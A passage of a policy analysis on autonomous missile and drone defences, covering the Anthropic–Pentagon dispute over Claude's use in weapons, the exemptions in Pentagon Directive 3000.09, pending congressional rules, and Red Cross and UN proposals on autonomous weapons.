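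The Army's C-RAM guns already provide one answer to Michael's question, since an operator certifies each target even though incoming rockets and mortar bombs leave much less time than drones do. In the attack most like his example, which killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, the radar never detected the drone, so an autonomous laser relying on that radar would not have fired.

### What a language model would do

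Claude is a language model, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes as software trained on huge amounts of data to find patterns in language and produce humanlike responses. It can also act for its user when given access to other programs. Radar and fire-control software, by contrast, repeats its tracking calculations many times a second, and engineers can test the results against known physics.

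A language model usually needs a second or more to produce an answer. In one second, a missile flying at five times the speed of sound travels 1.7 km, so Claude would be a poor choice for steering an interceptor. It could help more with slower tasks, such as comparing a launch with published notices of satellite launches, finding contradictions between intelligence reports, or recommending which site to defend if there are too few interceptors. It might also write or check fire-control code months before an attack. As an agent connected to the command system, it could even give the order to fire.

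These uses carry different risks. If Claude summarises an intelligence report wrongly, an officer with another source may notice. If it writes faulty code, engineers have time to find the error. But if it mistakenly decides to launch, the attack begins at once. Neither Albergotti nor The Philadelphia Inquirer specifies which task Claude would have performed in Michael's missile scenario. Most of the useful tasks would have left the decision to fire with a person or conventional software, and so might not have needed an exception.

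### Is the missile-defence exception consistent?

Amodei argued that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and cannot be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops, according to Fortune (2026). He told Michael that he based this view on Anthropic's own training and testing, but the court's summary of his emails gives no error rates. He made the claim in February, and models have improved considerably since, so each new one needs fresh tests. The systems should be compared with the human crews who would otherwise do the job, since crews made serious mistakes with Patriot and aboard the USS Vincennes.

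Taken literally, the exception for missile defence contradicts the claim. US policy defines a system that selects and fires on missiles by itself as an autonomous weapon, yet Anthropic was willing to let Claude automate missile defence. The company could reply that reliability depends on the task. A missile has nobody aboard, there may be too little time for a person to decide, and many people may die if nothing is done. An error rate that is unacceptable in a weapon that selects people in a city might be acceptable in one that fires at objects falling on the city from space.

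This reply works only if the target is a missile. "Missile defence" describes what the crew intends to shoot at, but the target may be something else. An exception defined by purpose would have covered both the Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 and the crew of the USS Gettysburg in 2024, because each thought it was firing at a missile.

Anthropic's position would be more consistent if the exception depended on conditions instead, such as closed airspace, a tested error rate for that model, and a time limit on automatic fire. Conditions would also answer part of Michael's complaint about exceptions. He could not list every future use of AI, but a rule about airspace and error rates can apply to weapons not yet invented.

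### Who should set the limits

The objection to Anthropic's limits starts with the fact that Amodei answers to his company, whereas the president and Congress, who answer for the armed forces, are elected by Americans. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

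Soldiers under attack cannot stop to check a supplier's contract, and a defence built from ten companies' products might have to follow ten different sets of restrictions. A supplier also gains influence once the armed forces depend on it. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that Claude was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove it, and a supplier that withdrew its consent during such a period could do real harm.

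Anthropic replies that it never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its lawyers accept that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. They object to the Pentagon using a law against sabotage to punish a company for its public statements and negotiating position. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. Manufacturers also routinely set limits on what their products can safely do, as when an engine maker refuses to certify an engine above a certain temperature, and setting such limits does not give them command of the military.

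The "all lawful uses" standard governs what the Pentagon may do with a model, but it does not address Amodei's objection that the model might do it badly. A crew that reasonably mistakes an airliner for a missile can shoot it down without breaking the law.

Anthropic has the better case on its right to refuse, but the Pentagon has the better case against requiring consent during an attack. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, he was right to reject that requirement but wrong to conclude that no written exception could work. The disagreement about autonomous weapons is also easier to settle than the one about surveillance, which concerns values and can't be resolved by testing. The limit on autonomous weapons is based on reliability, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each Claude model before deployment, so a contract could lift that limit once a model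 passed agreed tests.

One supplier's refusal gives the public little protection. Michael said Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Military Times reports that Northrop Grumman and BAE have each found AI partners for missile defence. Anthropic's limits could keep Claude out of an autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon could build the same weapon with another model, perhaps a less reliable one. A public rule would bind every supplier and the Pentagon. Albergotti cites an argument in Lawfare that Congress should write that rule instead of leaving it to bargaining between a defence secretary and a chief executive. Bills on the subject are now before Congress, and a presidential memorandum addresses part of it.

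## The US directive on autonomous weapons and its exemption for defence

The bills and the memorandum build on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023.

The directive does not ban weapons that fire by themselves, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, although news reports sometimes describe it that way. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, called the revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive prohibits no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive does require senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons, but automatic defences against missiles and drones can often skip that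 approval under an exemption in paragraph 1.2.d.

### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on, regardless of how advanced its software is. Phalanx therefore qualifies in automatic mode, even though it uses a simple test of speed and course. A neural network that only suggests targets to a gunner doesn't qualify, because the gunner still decides whether to fire.

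The directive's glossary counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. They must be designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, treats supervised weapons as a separate category and equates autonomy with having a human out of the loop. This division is simpler, but under it supervised weapons would not need an exemption.

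A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon, as long as a person decides what it attacks. Missiles that lock on after launch also qualify if crews use them in ways that make their seekers likely to detect only the chosen targets. This condition can fail badly, as it did in Hawley's account of the Patriot interceptor that homed in on Lieutenant White's jet.

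### Two reviews by senior officials

An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development, which usually starts after the preliminary design. Before the weapon enters service, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

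At the first review, the officials check that the design will let commanders exercise judgment over the use of force, that the weapon will keep to a set time and area, and that its targeting logic accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. At the second, they require realistic tests, trained crews and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

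If the Pentagon later makes substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment, it has to repeat both reviews. Repeating the reviews might have revealed Patriot's problem in 1991, when the Army used it against targets faster than its designers had expected. But a Patriot battery defending a base would probably be exempt from this rule.

The deputy defense secretary can waive both reviews for "urgent military need". The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

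### Paragraph 1.2.d

The directive exempts four kinds of use from senior review. Three of these cover particular types of weapon. The first type is semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use. The second is weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, such as a jammer that disables a drone. The third is supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment.

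To qualify for the remaining exemption, which matters most for air defence, a weapon must be one that operators can stop. It must engage materiel targets, meaning objects such as missiles and drones rather than people, in "local defense" against an attack that is time-critical or large enough to saturate the defence. It must protect an installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship, with people aboard. The weapon can be part of a network and need not be located at the installation it defends.

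These conditions resemble the ones that made automatic fire tolerable on warships, where a crew was present and had only seconds to act. But the exemption does not require airspace clear of other aircraft or a tested error rate. It also depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, so a weapon does not lose the exemption by misidentifying a target. In 2003, a Patriot crew fired at the British Tornado after their system classed it as a missile. A battery that made the same mistake in automatic mode could meet every condition.

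Pentagon acquisition guidance must require officials to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require them to publish these records or send them to Congress. Commanders need senior approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside the four exemptions, so a captain could not decide alone to fire a ship's automatic gun at a village ashore.

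The law requires a yearly report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. If the Pentagon uses "autonomous" in the Congressional Research Service's narrower sense, the report will omit supervised air defences, the autonomous weapons that US forces have used most.

### Duties that remain

An exempt weapon does not need the senior review but must still meet the directive's other requirements. Its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. For Phalanx, the captain makes that decision by allowing automatic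 mode.

Officials have described the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that, under the directive, a human "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and the Auto-Special mode on an Aegis ship fires without a human in the loop.

The services must test exempt weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and retest them after changes. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator. Lawyers must still review each weapon, and the services must certify that its operators are trained.

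Retesting learned models is demanding. The directive calls for engineers to be able to retrain a model rapidly on new data, but showing that mistakes are rare takes roughly 3,000 error-free encounters, or a month of testing at 100 a day. A unit that retrained its model every week to keep up with new Russian drones would never finish testing a version before replacing it. Engineers can reuse recorded encounters, but the recordings won't include anything that has appeared since they were made.

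The directive addresses opacity most directly where it calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It weakens this requirement by asking only for a level of transparency "appropriate" to the harm a mistake could do, and by not identifying the relevant personnel. If they are engineers, the Patriot of 1991 would have passed, because anyone with access to the program could confirm the clock error by reading it, but it would have failed if they include the crew. A neural network whose inner layers nobody can interpret might fail either way, although an official could decide that test results and a record of the training data are sufficient explanation.

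Operators must also receive "transparent feedback on system status". This requirement had been in force for almost two years when the crew of the USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets without knowing that the ship's IFF was failing. Such a requirement has little effect unless someone checks that the equipment meets it.

There are recent signs that such checks are weak. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, though the Israelis discovered Patriot's clock error through monitoring in the field. The office that teaches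 those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and it included early-stage projects and tools other than weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut its independent testing office by two-thirds.

### Four weapons under the exemption

The table shows how the exemption for local defence applies to four weapons, each in a mode where it selects targets by itself. If an operator selected every target, all four would be semi-autonomous and would need no senior review.

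| Condition | Ship's gun | Base defence laser | Networked interceptor drone | Space-based interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators can stop it | Yes | Yes | Only while the radio link works | Depends on the design |
| Materiel target | Yes, against missiles | Yes, against drones | Yes, against drones | Yes, against missiles |
| Local defence | Yes | Yes | Depends on how far it flies | Hard to argue |
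| Time-critical or saturation attack | Yes | Yes for a swarm, doubtful for one slow drone | Yes for a swarm or a jet drone | Yes while the engines burn |
| Protects a crewed platform or staffed installation | Yes | Yes | Yes for a base, doubtful for a city | Doubtful |
| Senior review | Not needed | Probably not needed | Depends on its use | Probably needed |

The ship's gun clearly qualifies for the exemption as long as it fires only at missiles. If it also fired by itself at crewed aircraft or small crewed boats, the exemption would depend on whether a vehicle with people inside counts as a materiel target. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms and does not discuss crewed vehicles. This is the most serious gap in the wording for air defence. If a crewed fighter counts as materiel, a supervised system can select it and shoot it down without any senior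 review. Otherwise, a system meant to automatically engage both missiles and crewed aircraft needs that review.

Mounting the same gun on an uncrewed vessel would bring it under the exemption for defending uncrewed craft, which does not mention local defence, saturation or time pressure. The Navy could then let the gun fire automatically at a slow drone, even with ten minutes to examine the target. The conditions are looser for an uncrewed vessel than for a crewed one, even though losing the vessel matters less than losing a crew and a mistaken shot can do just as much harm.

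The directive defines a supervised weapon as one "designed to" let operators intervene, so the base laser might qualify if it had a working off switch, even if every soldier on the base were asleep. The separate duties to exercise human judgment and care should rule that out, but they do not specify how many people must be awake or how closely they must watch.

A laser might avoid the supervision condition. The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force does not require a supervisor, and the directive's glossary defines neither "non-lethal" nor "non-kinetic". Military writers often call lasers non-kinetic because they fire no projectile, and burning a hole in a drone kills nobody directly. The exemption better fits a laser that only blinds a drone's camera than one that brings the drone down over a road, where burning wreckage could kill someone.

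Many drones that fly over American bases may be there to watch. The exemption for local defence covers "attempted" attacks, and a camera drone circling a runway may not be attempting one. A commander who wanted a gun to shoot down such drones automatically would have trouble relying on the exemption.

A networked interceptor drone could change category during a flight. A system like MaXon's, in which an operator selects a track and the drone flies to it, is semi-autonomous at launch. If the drone loses the track and searches for another Shahed, it has selected a target itself. If jamming has also cut the radio link, nobody can stop it, so it no longer meets the condition for a supervised weapon. A designer could keep it within the exemption by making it abandon the attack whenever the link fails, but an enemy could then defeat it with a jammer.

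The directive sets no maximum distance for "local" defence. An interceptor with a range of 25 km may protect a base while flying over several towns. The directive does not define "installation" either, so it is uncertain whether a unit defending a city like Kyiv would qualify. The exemption applies equally whether a system recognises targets with a neural network or a fixed speed threshold, so the Pentagon reviews a simple autonomous weapon for attack more closely than an opaque one for defence.

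Golden Dome's orbital interceptors seem to require a senior review under the directive. A lawyer could argue that they are exempt as part of a networked defence of American bases, but "local" defence would then cover half the planet, and nobody may know whether a missile is heading for a base while its engines are burning. Emil Michael, who argued with Anthropic about autonomous missile defence, would be one of the three officials deciding whether development could begin. He has said publicly that automatic fire in space carries little risk, but the other two would also have to agree.

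### The doctrine, the memorandum and the missing update

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces fire at. The document is unpublished, but Bloomberg News obtained it, and NDTV carries the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter foresees a move from humans in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says clear ethical guidelines are needed, but does not provide any.

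Air defence crews have monitored machines in this way for decades. The doctrine covers joint targeting in general, so it could extend the practice to ground targets, which often allow more time to decide and are more likely to have people inside or nearby. The directive requires joint doctrine to comply with it, so a system that chose ground targets for attack would still need both senior reviews or a waiver. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

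On 5 June, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and called for annual reviews after that. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. It must also fit a wider policy of removing "unnecessary barriers" while keeping AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. That policy also requires that no company be able to disable a system that troops depend on, a provision that followed the dispute with Anthropic.

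The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition fits on-the-loop supervision better than approval of each shot. For an interceptor that reaches its target in six seconds, corrective action may mean only preventing the next shot. The memorandum does not mention human judgment, so it neither protects the directive's main standard nor orders its removal.

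There was no public sign of the updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. If it did finish the update, the congressional defence committees should know, because the defence act for fiscal 2024 gives the secretary 30 days to notify them of any change and explain it.

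### Recording delay as a risk

While the update was pending, Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to speed up defences against drones. On 5 November he signed a corrected memo under which officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, quotes his promise that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and the corrected version drops a line about a deputy general counsel helping to coordinate reviews before fielding.

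Hegseth has a point about delay, since a refusal can leave a base undefended and, without a record, nobody would count that harm. But an official who refuses a request must now explain the decision to a task force whose purpose is to stop drones, and Vincent mentions no similar record for approvals that lead to a wrong shot. Officials will lean toward approval, as a crew does when its commanders punish missed missiles and overlook near misses. Recording both kinds of error would remove the imbalance without slowing any defence.

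Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command working by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command would have "service-like authorities", so it might buy autonomous weapons as well as direct their use. The 2023 directive assigns design and testing mainly to the military services, and use to the combatant commands. An updated directive would need to specify who checks the command's weapons if the same headquarters is responsible for fielding them quickly.

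### The Senate's provisions

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would put much of the directive into law, including the senior reviews, so a defence secretary could no longer drop them unilaterally. It would also specify part of what human judgment requires. According to Liang, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end an engagement, and return to manual control through a fail-safe. They must also receive enough data to monitor the weapon, and the system must record the data and logic behind its target selection. The draft would ban autonomy and AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology elsewhere.

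The record-keeping rule would have helped with Patriot in 1991, when American commanders refused to attach recorders. For a weapon with fixed rules, the log could show which rule a target met. For a neural network, it could store the image, the scores and the model version so that investigators could replay the decision, although they might still not learn from the log why the model scored a friendly drone as a Shahed.

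The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could provide the kind of count missing for Patriot in 2003. As with Phalanx, calculating an error rate would also require records of the hours spent in automatic mode and the harmless aircraft nearby.

NOTUS points out that the Senate text still does not describe an appropriate level of judgment. An operator with a stop button and a screen full of data meets the requirements for intervention and monitoring, even if there is never time to use either. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, directing it to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. However, it does include a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

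None of this was law by early December. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and that the House passed its own bill 216 to 212 on 22 July. In mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described the bill's support for the new command as shaky.

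If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The provisions might still survive, because Democrats take control of both chambers that day and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the text the Senate provisions are based on, is in line to lead the Senate committee.

### Proposals to tighten the definitions

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because a person selects the target, but the target can be a group. The directive allows a particular flight of enemy aircraft, for example, but not a whole class of targets, such as every tank of one model. A group can also change after the operator has approved it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm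 may hunt for them one by one.

Air defence has the same problem. Approving ten drones at once is one of the best ways to keep a person in the loop during a mass raid, but a Shahed flies about 60 km in 20 minutes, and in that time the group may split up or mix with Ukrainian interceptors. A tighter definition could limit the approval to the ten tracks the operator saw and cancel it for any track the radar loses. This would be easy to program and would slow the defence only when a track drops out, though that happens most often in crowded raids, when operators are busiest.

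*Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that favours faster adoption, identifies a different weakness. Officials tend to apply the directive to the flying weapon itself, while the decision to attack may come from software elsewhere in the network. An interceptor that only carries out commands looks semi-autonomous even if software issued them. CSIS would therefore count any software agent as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets through the weapons it commands.

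The directive's current wording arguably covers this already. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets chosen by an operator, and the glossary defines an operator as a person. If software in Golden Dome's command system picks the target, no operator has chosen it, so the software and interceptor together form an autonomous weapon. But the directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so a programme office could treat the software as command equipment only. CSIS's definition would close that gap. CSIS also suggests that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is too broad because it could include a program that summarises intelligence or schedules fuel deliveries.

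### A legal minimum and the cost in seconds

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. But he saw a role for Congress in passing a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. The Congressional Research Service lists options ranging from putting the directive into law to denying funding for particular weapons. A statute would outlast changes of defense secretary, but one that only repeats "appropriate levels of human judgment" would not define the minimum level required.

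A minimum could be a length of time, such as the five seconds ARI proposes for a human decision. Without ARI's exemption for time-critical defence, such a rule would have very uneven effects.

| Defence | What five seconds would cost |
|---|---|
| Ship facing an 850-metre-per-second missile detected at 28 km | First interception at about 12 km instead of 14 km |
| Orbital interceptor with a reach of 700 km | 25 km of reach, or about 7.5% more interceptors |
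| Turret with a one-kilometre range facing a 400 km/h drone | More than half the time the drone is in range |
| Ship's gun against a cruise missile one nautical mile away | Five of the last six seconds |

These figures, based on the examples in earlier sections, support the objection that fixed rules can stop a last-second defence from working. They also show that the objection is weak for longer-range weapons, where taking a short time for a human decision does little harm.

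The law could instead set a minimum that applies before the attack, by requiring a named person to switch on automatic fire for a limited time and area after checking what friendly and civilian aircraft are expected there. Neither this requirement nor the Senate's rules on records and testing would use up any of the six seconds when a missile is close, and a stop button would delay a shot only if somebody pressed it. But automatic fire might be off when a base is attacked without warning, as it was aboard the USS Stark, so the law would have to let commanders give permission in advance for periods of high alert.

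Such rules can still delay a new weapon by months, and people may die while testers wait for more data. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement. This is a good reason to test quickly and give troops limited versions of a weapon early, but a poor reason to skip testing, since a defence that fires on friendly aircraft may end up switched off, as Patriot largely was after 2003. The directive already exempts most of the urgently needed defences from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for others.

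Both ARI's exemption and the Pentagon's rely on the term "time-critical", which the directive does not define. Congress could define it as, for example, less than 30 seconds between a confirmed track and the last useful shot. That definition would cover a warship facing a supersonic missile but not a base with a single slow drone approaching from 28 km away.

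## International law and the United Nations negotiations

The Pentagon's directive binds only the US armed forces, but international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how armies may fight, applies to every side in an armed conflict. Almost none of it mentions autonomous weapons. Countries have argued for more than a decade at the United Nations in Geneva about whether to add rules on these weapons, and whether those rules should cover defences against missiles and drones.

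### Why an interception counts as an attack

Most of the existing rules apply to "attacks", which include defensive fire. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), therefore applies the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to every shot by an autonomous weapon.

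Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at that moment. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon is a military objective only in the morning. Enemy missiles are among the easiest targets to leave to a machine because they are always military objectives by their nature. Someone who switches on a gun can be confident that a missile arriving hours later will still be a lawful target.

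Lawyers disagree about whether an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it or when it selects a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross says it begins at activation, because nobody makes a legal judgement after that. On this view, a captain who puts a Phalanx gun in automatic mode must be satisfied that every shot it could take until someone switches it off would be lawful. Activating a weapon without knowing what might trigger it is itself an indiscriminate attack. If a gun near a working airport selects targets only by minimum speed, and that minimum is low enough to include Shahed drones, the gun could also fire at landing airliners. Switching it on would be unlawful even if it only ever hit Shaheds.

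Commanders must also take all feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and cancelling an attack that turns out to be wrong. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so commanders must do more when they have more time. A ship's crew with 33 seconds to respond must do most of its checking in advance, by learning which flights are due. An operator with ten minutes before a slow drone arrives can and should look at it through a camera. The ICRC adds that a commander cannot use a weapon's speed to excuse skipping precautions. The law may require a slower weapon that lets a person intervene, if one would have worked.

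When it is unclear whether an object is protected, the attacker must assess whether the evidence justifies firing. The US Navy's 1991 manual left out this assessment when it told sailors short of time to assume that an aircraft without a correct IFF reply was an enemy.

Countries that have joined Protocol I must review each new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The ICRC wants another review whenever a change affects how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets. A unit that retrained its recognition model every week might need new tests and a legal review each time. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules.

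### People inside and underneath the target

An airliner is a civilian object, so a commander who fires at one after skipping a feasible check has broken humanitarian law, though a reasonable mistake after careful checks may not be a violation. The law defines an attack as violence against the adversary, so its rules on attacks offer little protection to friendly aircraft. The deaths of three airmen killed by Patriot missiles in 2003 were therefore mainly a matter for military boards. A treaty that only restated humanitarian law would do little to protect allied pilots.

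Enemy pilots are lawful targets while flying, but Protocol I protects anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress. An automatic gun that keeps firing at a falling wreck could kill a pilot who has bailed out.

Drones complicate the idea of a target that is military by nature. A Shahed is clearly such a target, because its only use is as a weapon. A shop-bought quadcopter may be used to film a wedding or drop a grenade, so it is probably a military objective only while an army is using it for military purposes. Camera images often don't show whether that is the case.

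When a missile or drone is shot down over a town, the main danger comes from falling wreckage, unexploded warheads and stray bullets. Harm from all of these counts under the proportionality rule, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Ignoring air resistance, the wreck of a Shahed hit at a height of 1,000 metres lands about 730 metres farther on, and that of a 400 km/h jet drone about 1.6 km. A gun crew that waits 20 seconds before hitting a Shahed moves the crash site by about a kilometre, perhaps from a housing estate to a river. Fire-control software with a map of where people live could time its shots this way automatically.

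Shooting down a drone drops wreckage, but letting it through often means that a working warhead hits instead. Suppose, for illustration, that an armed drone left alone kills two people on average, while its wreckage or an unarmed decoy kills 0.1. If a third of the drones are decoys and the crew can't tell which, letting one through kills about 1.4 people on average, compared with 0.1 if the crew shoots it down, so shooting is clearly better. The legal test doesn't easily accommodate this comparison, because saving residents is not obviously a military advantage, but any sensible commander would count it.

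### What the Red Cross would ban and restrict

The ICRC considers the existing rules too general and wants a treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and those designed or used to target people. All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The treaty would also limit how long each weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of strikes it makes. Each weapon would need either a human supervisor able to switch it off in time or a way to destroy or disable itself.

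Earlier treaties show that governments can ban the use of a weapon against people and still allow its use against objects. The 1997 treaty on landmines prohibits mines that a person sets off but permits those meant for vehicles. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers did not stop armies from developing lasers to use against equipment. An older precedent is a 1907 convention that required certain contact mines at sea to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

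The ICRC says its proposed limits mostly match current practice, since armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects, away from civilians and under supervision. The table compares three air defences with the proposed limits, assuming each fires autonomously.

| Proposed condition | Phalanx in open water | Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | Machine-gun turret in Kyiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can predict its effects | Largely, from speed and course | Poorly, since training did not cover its known misclassifications | Depends on tests of its recognition software |
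| Targets are military by nature | Yes, against missiles | Yes, if identified correctly | Yes, against Shaheds |
| Small area and limited time | Yes, if the crew limits the time | No, it had a long range and operated for weeks | Small area, and the time depends on the crew |
| No civilians present | Yes | Not guaranteed | No |
| Someone can stop it in time | Only just, in the last seconds | Sometimes | Mainly by switching it off beforehand |

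Phalanx at sea comes close to meeting every condition. The Kyiv turret fails one because it protects a city. Taken literally, a rule against operating where civilians are present would prohibit automatic fire in the places where a missed drone is most likely to kill them. The rule would work better for air defence if it required closed airspace and an acceptable place for wreckage to fall. Kyiv could also keep a person to approve each burst. That would take the turret outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, but it would use up some of the nine seconds in which the turret can hit a jet drone.

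The proposed ban on targeting people would not protect fighter pilots. In the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ban covers weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or that use a target profile representing a person. A fighter jet's radar signature represents an aircraft, and the ICRC lists fighter jets among objects that are military by nature.

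### Would learned recognition count as unpredictable?

The ICRC worries most about weapons that continue to learn after activation, because they may start to fire in circumstances that no user foresaw. A recognition model whose weights stay fixed during use avoids that problem but can still be opaque.

The legality of such a model may depend on whether a ban uses "or" or "and". The summary of the ICRC's position paper proposes banning weapons whose effects cannot be sufficiently "understood, predicted or explained", while the detailed recommendations say "understood, predicted and explained". Read strictly, the first version bans a weapon only if all three are impossible, and the second bans it if any one is. If tests showed that a model misidentifies one friendly drone in 1,000 in clear weather, but nobody could explain why, its effects in those conditions would be predictable but unexplained,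 so only the second version could ban it. The ICRC probably did not intend this difference, but negotiators would have to settle it.

The position paper also expresses doubt that a commander can reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms whose performance is known only as a set of probabilities. As a general standard this would be too strict, since Phalanx crews also know only the probability that a burst will hit. A more useful standard is whether the probabilities have been measured in conditions similar to those in which the system will be used. A model tested only in summer should count as unpredictable in snow until someone tests it there.

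### How the Geneva text treats defences

The negotiations take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes that the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement.

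The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In the Government of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed the inclusion of existing defensive systems as one of several controversial points.

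On 4 September 2026, the day the group adopted its report, in den Bosch explained how it had settled that point. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Phalanx is therefore included even though its purpose is defensive. The definition also applies when the target is a missile with no one aboard. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from earlier that week, Japan's delegate says that another part of the definition covers systems that cause no deaths.

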